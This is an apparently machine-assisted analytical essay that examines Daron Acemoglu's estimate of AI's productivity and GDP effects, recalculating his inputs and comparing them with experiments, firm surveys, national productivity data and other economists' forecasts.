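The quarter is a guess, as he more or less says, but changing it has little effect on the total. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, it would be 0.66%. The adjustment may also count the same problem twice. Firms probably find it unprofitable to give AI the tasks it does badly, and the 23% was already supposed to exclude unprofitable tasks.

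### From productivity to GDP

TFP leaves out the extra equipment that firms buy when a new technology makes it worthwhile, so GDP should rise by more than TFP. Acemoglu estimates that GDP will rise by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years if investment grows in proportion to productivity.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same range. It assumes labour receives 57% of income and capital 43%. If firms expand their capital by 0.66%, the same as the rise in TFP, the extra capital adds 0.43 × 0.66%, or 0.28%, and GDP grows by 0.94% in total. If they expand it as fast as GDP, GDP grows by 0.66% ÷ 0.57, or 1.16%.

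Acemoglu's most generous case gives a GDP increase of 1.4% to 1.56%, assuming that firms invest as heavily as they did in response to earlier automation technologies. His less generous case includes the discount for hard-to-learn tasks and gives no more than 0.90%. He adds that the GDP figures slightly overstate AI's benefits. People have to consume less to pay for the additional investment, so the part of the increase that comes from extra capital does not make them better off. Rising energy use by AI models would also add to measured GDP without being a benefit.

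### Why Fortune's number is 0.55%

Fortune's 0.55% matches an earlier draft of the paper, not the published article. Cowen's April 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quotes the draft's abstract, which gives an estimate of 0.71% before the adjustment for hard tasks and 0.55% after it. By October, when the journal *Economic Policy* put the article online, these estimates had fallen to 0.66% and 0.53%.

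The reduction from 0.71% to 0.66% probably comes from using a lower figure for labour's share of costs. Multiplying the 27% labour saving by a labour share of 57% gives an overall saving of about 15.4%, and the formula then gives roughly 0.7%. The published article's overall saving of 14.4% implies a labour share nearer 53%.

A difference of 0.02 points is trivial in a forecast this uncertain. The estimate's age is more notable, since the figure readers saw in June 2026 dated from April 2024 and was based largely on experiments from 2023. Lichtenberg also described it as what AI "will actually deliver", but Acemoglu had presented it as an upper limit.

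*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on competition and AI governance, contains a bigger mistake: it gives Acemoglu's estimate as about 0.55% annual growth over ten years. That would compound to 5.6% over the decade, about ten times the 0.55% total he predicted.

### What the paper leaves out

Acemoglu describes four ways AI can raise productivity and estimates the gains from two of them, taking over tasks from people and helping people with tasks they keep. The other two count as zero in his total. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same four channels in examining why his forecast is so much lower than those of many other economists.

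Acemoglu leaves out gains from improving work that machines already do. For example, generative AI could improve automated IT security systems. His reason is that generative AI mostly affects different tasks from the ones that robots and older software took over. That is a reasonable description of office work in 2023, but it is less convincing for software. Much of the economy already runs on software, and AI that writes better code can improve programs that no longer involve any workers.

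The other channel the estimate leaves out is new tasks for people, which he takes to include reorganizing production around the technology. He thinks new tasks could raise productivity by more than the two channels he measures, but he sees little sign that AI research is aimed at them.

He does consider new tasks that do harm, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and computer attacks. He roughly estimates the damage using a study of Instagram and TikTok by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that people will pay to use these apps when everyone else does, but would prefer that nobody used them. Acemoglu infers that every $53 of monthly revenue per user comes with a $19 loss of welfare. If such activities added 2% to GDP, welfare would fall by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. He calls the exercise very speculative, and it is a stretch to apply figures from social media to everything from deepfakes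 to spending on IT security. But he is right to warn that GDP could rise while people become worse off.

Of the choices behind the estimate, his decision to exclude science has held up least well. In 2024 he mentioned AI's successes with protein folding and new crystal structures, but left out its effect on the process of discovery because large-scale advances of this sort did not seem likely within ten years. Two years later he himself described real advances in science. Better research tools could raise productivity across the whole economy, including in work that chatbots cannot do.

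These gains may still arrive slowly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, cites the economist Jones's argument that research steps that are hard to speed up become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. For example, a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still has to go through clinical trials. Acemoglu could be right that science will add little to GDP by 2034, but he would need this argument about delays, because in 2024 he argued that the advances themselves were unlikely.

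### Changing the inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the total. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with another from 2024 by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula. Their median estimate is that AI will add nearly 0.7 percentage points to TFP growth every year, or about 7% over a decade. Acemoglu's figure is near the bottom of their wide range.

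So the two sides agree on the theory but disagree about the inputs. The table shows how the ten-year gain changes with the inputs, before any discount for hard-to-learn tasks.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's published inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Half of exposed tasks are profitable | 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
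| All exposed tasks are profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI removes all labour cost from the profitable tasks | 19.9% | 23% | 53% | 2.4% |
| All three inputs double | 39.8% | 46% | 28.8% | 5.3% |

Changing only one input would not bring the estimate close to Aghion and Bunel's 7%. Even if every exposed task were worth doing with AI, the gain would be under 3%. But doubling all three inputs would multiply the estimate by eight, and none of the doubled values is absurd.

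*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), published in December 2025 by an economist at Yale University, gives a much higher estimate. Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks that took about 26 minutes each. Merali randomly gave some of them one of thirteen language models and left the rest without AI. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it highly.

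People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, because they finished faster, and their work was also better. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%. Merali assumes that this trend will continue and takes the midpoint of the coming decade as the average. By then a person with AI would be 2.75 times as fast as a person without it, a gain of 175%. Putting this into Acemoglu's framework gives:

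0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20% over ten years

The 0.57 is labour's share of costs. Merali makes two changes besides the experimental data. One is to drop the 23% step, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That is fair about the model's price, but it leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a business, which Acemoglu considers one of the main obstacles.

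The other change looks like a mistake. Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, but Merali enters a 175% gain in speed. A cost saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%. Using 64% lowers the result from 20% to 7.2%, and restoring the 23% lowers it further to 1.7%.

These corrected figures are still 2.5 to 11 times Acemoglu's 0.66%, and they are better evidence against him than the headline 20%. Merali used newer models and a wider range of professional work than the 2023 experiments did. Even without the forecast of future progress, the 81% gain that Merali measured gives about 1.2% after the 23% step is applied, nearly double Acemoglu's result.

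The experiment also provides some support for his idea about hard tasks. On tasks that required several steps and outside tools, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. The smaller gain is a little over a fifth of the larger one, close to the quarter that Acemoglu guessed. This may be a coincidence, because the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, the participants' chatbots had little access to tools, and a task with many steps can still have a clear measure of success.

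On the analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 for quality, while people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. People therefore made the strongest models' work worse. If this holds outside the experiment, companies would gain much more from handing whole tasks to AI than from giving their staff AI assistants, and Acemoglu's 27% saving would be far too low for those tasks. Buying a better model would also do little for the quality of work as long as people keep rewriting what it produces.

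### Does the theorem hold for large changes?

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, and many people expect AI's effects to be large. The theorem treats a task's share of total costs as fixed, but that share can change when the task becomes much cheaper and the economy uses more of it.

The effect of speeding up some tasks depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and appear in court on set dates. Faster drafting does not double the number of cases the lawyer can finish. Jones makes the same point about whole economies, using the term "weak links" for the slow steps that hold back everything that depends on them.

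Merali's numbers show how much this can matter. Exposed tasks make up 19.9% of work, and labour accounts for 57% of their cost, so the affected labour is 11.3% of all costs. Suppose AI makes that part of the economy 2.75 times as productive.

If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, like the lawyer's drafting and court appearances, total output rises by 7.8%. If it uses twice as much of a task whenever the price halves, so that spending on the task stays the same, output rises by about 12%. If it uses four times as much, output rises by 19.9%. This last case matches Merali's 20%, so that figure could be right, but only if demand for work such as reports and data analysis rises this sharply when prices fall.

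With fixed proportions, even if AI did all the exposed work instantly and for free, costs would fall by 11.3% and output could rise by no more than about 13%. A larger gain would require either much more substitution or a much larger share of exposed tasks.

Acemoglu's inputs are small enough that the three cases give similar results. With a 14.4% cost saving on 4.6% of tasks, they give 0.66%, 0.71% and 0.77%. Hulten's theorem works well enough for inputs of this size, so criticism of his use of it is misdirected. The main dispute is whether those inputs, and the decision to leave out science and new tasks, are reasonable for the coming decade.

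### Acemoglu's revision in July 2026

On Conversations with Tyler on 15 July 2026, less than a month after the Fortune interview, Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to change his estimates, given that models seemed to be improving at an accelerating pace and Anthropic had become a trillion-dollar company. Acemoglu said he would, though "the general point remains".

Acemoglu said he would still write the paper as a response to what he called the industry's "crazy estimates", and would change only the numbers, not the method. The models had advanced faster than he expected in 2023 and 2024, but the applications that businesses need before they can use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He thought AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision, might speed this up. If small and medium-sized companies could buy many ready-made applications within two or three years,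 he said, "that would be a game-changer". But he expected slower progress, and said he would revise his estimate "up a little bit, but not radically".

In the formula, better models should raise the share of exposed tasks and the saving on each, while the shortage of applications limits the share that firms can profitably hand over to AI. Because the inputs multiply, slow adoption can offset much of the technical progress. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, provides some evidence for this part of his view. It found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far.

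Cowen then compared AI to the computer boom of 1995 to 1998, when productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point. He rejects the wildest forecasts about AI but said he "would be shocked" if it did not raise productivity growth by at least as much. Half a point a year for ten years comes to about 5%, which is what the formula gives when all three of Acemoglu's inputs double.

Acemoglu said such a gain would be "an amazing thing" and that he wished it were his prediction. He pointed out that the 1990s boom came from investments companies had made over the previous 20 years. From the mid-1970s or 1980 until 2008, productivity growth was not especially fast overall, despite some fast periods. He expects the decade from 2024 to 2034 to look similar, with "one or two years of very rapid growth".

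The reply is historically plausible, since a boom can come after a long wait and last only a few years, but it is harder to reconcile with his own figures. If AI added half a percentage point to TFP growth in a single year, that would be nearly all of the 0.53% he allowed for the decade, and a second such year would bring the total to 1%. Either AI will not cause the rapid years he expects, or his estimate has to rise by more than "a little bit".

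Even economists who think Silicon Valley is exaggerating now expect far more growth from AI than Acemoglu does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth of 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their "much more reasonable baseline" is 4% to 5%, which is two or three percentage points above the US economy's growth of roughly 2% a year in recent decades. Acemoglu's highest GDP estimate adds less than a sixth of a point a year.

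Acemoglu did not give Cowen a new estimate. Doubling his published estimate of 0.53% would give just over 1% for the decade, about a fifth of the gain Cowen strongly expects.

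## What productivity data show so far

Acemoglu's forecast covers the decade from 2024 to 2034, so about a quarter of it had passed by late 2026. At his published rate, AI should have raised total factor productivity by roughly 0.15% by then. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next, and later revisions to the figures also exceed it, so the data are a better test of forecasts of much larger gains.

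### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run the survey, partly to get busy executives to respond, and executives in every country got the same questions.

About 69% of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, though average use was only 1.5 hours. But 89% reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

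The finding that about nine in ten firms had no productivity gain from AI over three years is weaker evidence against AI optimism than it looks. Acemoglu's forecast implies a gain of about 0.2% over that period. If 89% of firms gained nothing and the other 11% gained an average of 2%, the overall gain would be 0.22%, close to his forecast. If those 11% gained an average of 10%, the overall gain would be 1.1%, far above it. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on how much the few successful firms gained, which the "nine in ten" figure doesn't measure. The three years also include 2023, when most firms had barely started using AI, and the survey closed before the much stronger models of 2026 came out.

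The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the gain would come from higher output and half from lower employment. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, about twice Acemoglu's main estimate of the GDP gain over a whole decade.

Executives know their own firms but have no track record of predicting AI's effects on them. When Yotzov and colleagues asked American employees the same questions, the employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so the two groups disagree even about the direction of the effect. The survey also used a crude measure of productivity, sales per employee, which rises when a firm raises its prices or pays a contractor to do what its staff used to do.

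Companies are more enthusiastic about AI when they speak to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that they increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although the effects are not clear in aggregate data. Executives have a reason to tell shareholders that an expensive technology is working, so the survey is probably a better guide to AI's effect on productivity.

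### Software

If AI is raising productivity anywhere, it should be in software, because programmers took it up early. Acemoglu makes an exception for coding when he complains about slow adoption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combines data on their activity with records of the AI tools they used, tracks what happens when they start using a tool, and compares them with similar developers.

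Tools that complete code as a programmer types raised the number of saved changes, called commits, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But projects increased by only 50% and releases by 30%, and total use of apps did not rise.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason for the gap. They analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers faster at coding, but somebody still had to check the code. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is an example of the "weak links" problem in the industry that was expected to benefit first.

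Experiments may also exaggerate the gains because researchers give the tool to everyone in the treatment group, whereas at work people mostly choose whether to use it. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* points out that skilled and experienced people may be more likely to take up AI, while experiments tend to find the largest gains among the less skilled. If so, the 27% labour saving that Acemoglu took from two experiments could be too high for ordinary workplaces, even though newer models can do more.

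Software could still matter a lot for the national total. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) is one early attempt to estimate this effect. Suppose that writing software makes up 2% of all costs in the economy, and that the same programmers now produce 30% more software, with each program worth as much as before. By Hulten's theorem, TFP rises by 0.6%, which is about what Acemoglu expects from all uses of AI by 2034. The assumption of equal value is the weak point, because if people are not using more apps, the extra releases may be worth much less than the old ones.

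### The information sector

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the US information sector grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the economy as a whole. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its productivity growth has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so the latest figure is about six percentage points above normal.

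The sector employs 1.8% of American workers, but by the bank's figures each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector makes up roughly 7% of the economy. Its six extra percentage points of growth equal about 0.4% of national output in one year. If AI had caused all of that extra growth and it were all TFP, the sector would have produced in one year most of the TFP gain Acemoglu estimates for ten years.

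The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The figure is for labour productivity, and the sector includes data centres. A company that fills a building with billions of dollars of new chips and hires a few dozen technicians will report very high output per worker, even if its TFP has not risen. The bank says only that "It seems possible". Separating the effect of better methods from that of more equipment would require TFP figures for the sector.

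### Has a productivity boom begun?

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's productivity gains are already visible in the national figures. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, which meant that output per worker was higher than previously thought. Brynjolfsson concluded that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

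The revision explains only a small part of the jump, because it removed 403,000 of roughly 160 million jobs, or about a quarter of one percent. Brynjolfsson also acknowledged that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

So far the data have not really confirmed that a harvest from AI is under way. Labour productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is above the old average but below Brynjolfsson's 2025 figure, whereas growth should be rising during a harvest. Growth was strong in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports. The previous three quarters must therefore have averaged only about 1.6%.

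The bigger problem for Brynjolfsson is that US productivity growth picked up in late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out, and firms could not have reorganized around a chatbot within a few months. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the pickup mostly predates the current wave of AI. But unlike Acemoglu, they think it "seems likely" that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity, with most of the adjustment still to come.

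Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the pickup differently. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and have been correcting this ever since. If a firm has ten employees but only enough work for nine, letting one go raises output per hour by 11% with no new technology. A firm can make this correction only once, so the gain does not become a trend.

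The totals fit this explanation fairly well. Labour productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% after 2022. Output grew at roughly its old pace, but firms added far fewer hours of work. In the computer boom of the late 1990s, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. Luck thinks today looks more like 2009, when the economy recovered from the financial crisis without much hiring.

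Successful automation would also reduce hours while output held steady, so the totals alone cannot distinguish between the explanations. Luck therefore compared industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most. Luck also tried six measures of industries' exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where hours would be cut or where productivity growth would speed up. But the detailed productivity data end in 2024, so these results rule out only effects large enough to change industry-wide figures by then.

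At first sight, this conflicts with *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), in which two Kansas City Fed economists found that productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI. Differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries from late 2023 to mid-2025.

The conflict mostly disappears when each industry is compared with its own past. AI use accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI. The likely explanation is that industries such as software were already growing fast before generative AI and adopted it early. Çakır Melek and Miller also found that the pickup was narrow. When they ranked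 industries by contribution, the bottom 64% of the economy added nothing on balance.

Luck also cites a San Francisco Fed measure that tries to remove the effect of working people and machines harder. For example, a factory that runs its machines for an extra shift each day produces more with the same equipment, but without a better method. After this adjustment, TFP grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

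That rate is far below what one would expect in a technology boom. It is close to what Acemoglu expects AI to add each year, but this is a coincidence, because the measure covers every source of TFP growth. AI could have added half a percentage point while other factors subtracted as much. A single year of data is also weak evidence, since the adjustment relies on estimates of how hard people are working.

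*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Feng's 2026 article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports two more opinions. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that TFP did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that it has been falling in 2026. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

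If Furman's estimate of half a percentage point is right, AI has already produced about half of the GDP gain in Acemoglu's main ten-year estimate, with most of the decade left. But Furman's figure is a judgement call, and others put it near zero. In November, Furman described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large".

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began assuming that AI would measurably raise output per worker. CSIS estimates that the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the recent speed-up in productivity growth turned out to be temporary.

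### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson's talk of a harvest comes from the idea of a productivity J-curve. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that a technology such as electricity or computing yields its benefits only after firms redesign their processes, train people and develop new business models. This work takes time and money but produces little that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, like the letter J.

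A hypothetical company has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year. When it assigns ten of them to rebuild its procedures around AI, sales fall to $18 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, which understates what the company produced because the statistics don't count the value of the new procedures. A few years later, those procedures let the same 100 people sell $24 million. Measured productivity is now a third above its low point, but this overstates the gain because it ignores what the reorganization cost.

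Furman told Yicai that firms fall into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and are getting large gains. He is optimistic because the first two groups can learn from the third, and because firms use only a small part of what current models can do.

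The J-curve is a sensible idea with good historical examples, but its defenders can use it to explain almost anything. They can read weak productivity as a sign that firms are investing, and strong productivity as a sign that the investment is producing results. In a note that Ma quotes, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI might or might not have a J-curve.

It also fits poorly with the data from 2023 to 2025. If firms were in the costly early phase then, measured productivity growth should have been low, but it was nearly twice its earlier rate. Defenders can plausibly reply that so few firms were reorganizing that they had little effect on the national figures, but then it is hard to see how the gains from reorganizing could have raised those figures in 2025.

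Acemoglu attributes the 1990s boom to 20 years of earlier investment, so he does not reject the history behind the J-curve. But his estimate counts gains from reorganization as zero, so a steep J-curve before 2034 would prove him wrong. If it came in 2040 instead, his estimate could still be right, even though AI would have turned out to be as important as its supporters claim.

### Data centres and GDP

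Nobody disputes the construction part of the AI boom. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which is larger relative to the economy than the railway boom was.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the AI buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. This is much smaller than the effect suggested by his earlier calculation, which found almost no US growth outside data centres and information technology. Many people took that calculation, which Lichtenberg (2025) reported in October 2025 in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, to mean that AI was holding up the economy.

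The main reason is imports. GDP counts only what is produced inside a country. When an American company buys $100 of servers and $75 of that comes from abroad, investment rises by $100 and net exports fall by $75, so GDP rises by $25. Data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, which leaves a contribution of about 0.3% of GDP.

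Furman ran the numbers through the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, which also accounts for higher interest rates discouraging other investment, such as housing. When he included the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, which leads shareholders to spend more because they feel richer, the total effect was about 0.6% of GDP, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman warns that this is one model, "not the definitive truth".

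Furman deliberately excluded productivity gains from AI, so the 0.6% would be the same even if the data centres produced nothing useful. A builder who moves from warehouses to data centres adds to AI investment without becoming more productive. If the boom gives an unemployed person a job, GDP and hours worked both rise, so output per hour doesn't necessarily rise.

A spending boom can also make productivity look better than it is. If unemployment falls by 0.3 points, roughly half of the extra 0.6% of output comes from unemployed people finding jobs. The rest must come from people joining the workforce, working longer, or producing more per hour. When a waiter serves more tables per hour on a busy night, measured labour productivity rises even though the waiter has learned nothing new. Once the data centres are running, they may also raise labour productivity by giving each worker more computing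 power. They will raise TFP only if firms get more out of that equipment than its cost would suggest.

### What would prove each side wrong

The forecasts differ enough that some of them will fail visibly within a few years.

| Forecast | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds about 0.5% to 0.7% to TFP from 2024 to 2034 | Several years of TFP growth half a point above normal, mostly in industries that use AI heavily |
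| Brynjolfsson | The payoff from AI began in 2025 | Labour productivity growth back at about 1.4% for several years |
| American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | AI raises their firms' productivity by 2.25% in three years | A repeat survey in early 2029 in which most firms still report no gain |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI adds nearly 0.7 points to TFP growth every year | No rise in TFP growth by about 2030, despite wide use of AI |
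| Moll and Imas | GDP growth of 4% to 5% a year as a baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | GDP growth still near 2% in the mid-2030s |

Some forecasts are too close together to tell apart in the national accounts. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, with the fastest growth in the early 2030s. That is about the same GDP gain as in Acemoglu's most generous case, and disappointing data before 2030 would not contradict either forecast.

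A boom in total productivity would not by itself refute Acemoglu, because something other than AI might have caused it. The annual figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* are more useful here than the quarterly headline figures, since they separate industries and account for extra equipment. If TFP growth sped up in law, finance and administration as well as in software, and firms were producing more and not just cutting hours, a total gain of 0.53% would be very hard to defend.

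As long as most firms barely use AI, slow productivity growth is weak evidence against Acemoglu's critics, who can say that the reorganization has not happened yet. Their view would be harder to defend if firms were running AI agents throughout their operations in 2029 or 2030 and TFP were still growing at its old rate.

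## Whether large gains require artificial general intelligence

Acemoglu treats AGI as a practical question because his forecast would be wrong if AI came to match people across most of the economy. He told Lichtenberg that it is "really relevant for these productivity projections".

Companies gain much from automation only where a machine is far cheaper or far better than a person. Current AI can be both when the instructions and the results are clear, but a lot of valuable work is what Acemoglu calls hard to learn, meaning that it depends on context and nobody can score the outcome. As long as people have to do that work, the total gain stays modest. He concludes that very large gains would require a system that can do nearly everything people do, and in June he doubted that such a system was close.

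This claim is only about automation. Acemoglu thinks new tasks could bring large gains without AGI. He gave Fortune the example of a tool that reliably picks out the best research in a field, ignores the worst, and lets a worker question it. On Conversations with Tyler, he called computational biology "super exciting" and said that none of the companies doing interesting AI drug discovery were using large language models. He complained that the pursuit of AGI through such models was "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources".

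### What an unreliable agent saves

Some of the best data on when automation is worthwhile come from OpenAI's own staff. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. Task length is measured by how long a person would take.

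Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents' success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

Suppose a task takes $100 of a researcher's time and checking an agent's attempt takes another $20. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the whole task from scratch. Excluding the cost of the agent itself, an agent that succeeds 79% of the time saves an average of $59 per task. The average saving falls to $26 at a 46% success rate and $5 at 25%.

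The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and most office work needs far less computing. Still, Merali's assumption that a model costs almost nothing next to a professional's wages does not hold for the heaviest users of agents.

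Longer tasks need more supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning was a small part of the agents' work, and much of the rest was coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and monitoring. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate on all of the researchers' work would probably be lower.

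So Acemoglu is right that a capable machine can save very little money, but the savings can change fast. The same calculation gives savings of $3 per task with March's success rate of 23%, and $26 per task seven months later.

### How much work AI would have to take over

Whether large gains need AGI depends on what counts as large. The table below makes the cautious assumption that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, so cheap reports cannot replace expensive plumbing. It also assumes that labour is 57% of all costs, as in Acemoglu's paper, and that AI does the listed work for free. The white-collar rows take white-collar work's share of all US wages, 74.2%, from *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

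| Work that AI does for nothing | Share of all costs | Gain in output | Extra growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-learn exposed tasks, on Acemoglu's figures | 8% | 9% | 0.9 points |
| All exposed tasks, on Acemoglu's figures | 11% | 13% | 1.2 points |
| Half of white-collar work | 21% | 27% | 2.4 points |
| All white-collar work | 42% | 73% | 5.7 points |
| 88% of all paid work | 50% | 100% | 7.2 points |

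The first row counts against Acemoglu's view. If AI did only the easy-to-learn part of the work he already counts as exposed, it would add more each year than Cowen expects and more than Aghion and Bunel's median estimate. This would not require AGI, but it would require cheap, reliable AI that firms used wherever they could. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find AI worthwhile for only 23% of exposed tasks.

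Automating half of white-collar work would be enough to add the two or three percentage points to growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. An AI could do that half and still be very bad at the rest, so it would not have to be AGI in any strict sense.

Acemoglu's claim is better supported at the bottom of the table. Doubling GDP in ten years, which Korinek and Suh took as their baseline, would mean automating nearly all paid work. Even AGI might not be enough for that without robots, because most definitions of AGI cover only intellectual work.

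The 27% gain depends heavily on the assumption that AI does the work at zero cost. If AI saved only half the cost of the white-collar work it took over, the gain would shrink to about 12%. The table also assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining jobs and that firms can separate tasks from one another. Murugan and colleagues cite critics who doubt that tasks can be separated this way, because they often come in chains and one bad step can spoil the rest. If a report takes ten steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 60% of the reports come out right.

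Earlier technologies raised productivity greatly without any intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though they transformed the economy. But factories needed decades to reorganize around electricity, and Acemoglu's forecast ends in 2034. AGI may matter more for whether large gains can come within ten years than for how large they eventually are.

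### June's limits and November's proof

According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu thought in June that current models could not make non-obvious connections across different fields and failed where human judgement was most valuable. In July he told Cowen that he saw nobody, himself included, using AI to generate ideas they could not have had without it, and that economists were mostly using it to save labour.

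On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found it with Alpöge's guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof ran to 17 million lines, too many for a person to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who does not work for Anthropic, also confirmed that version by computer.

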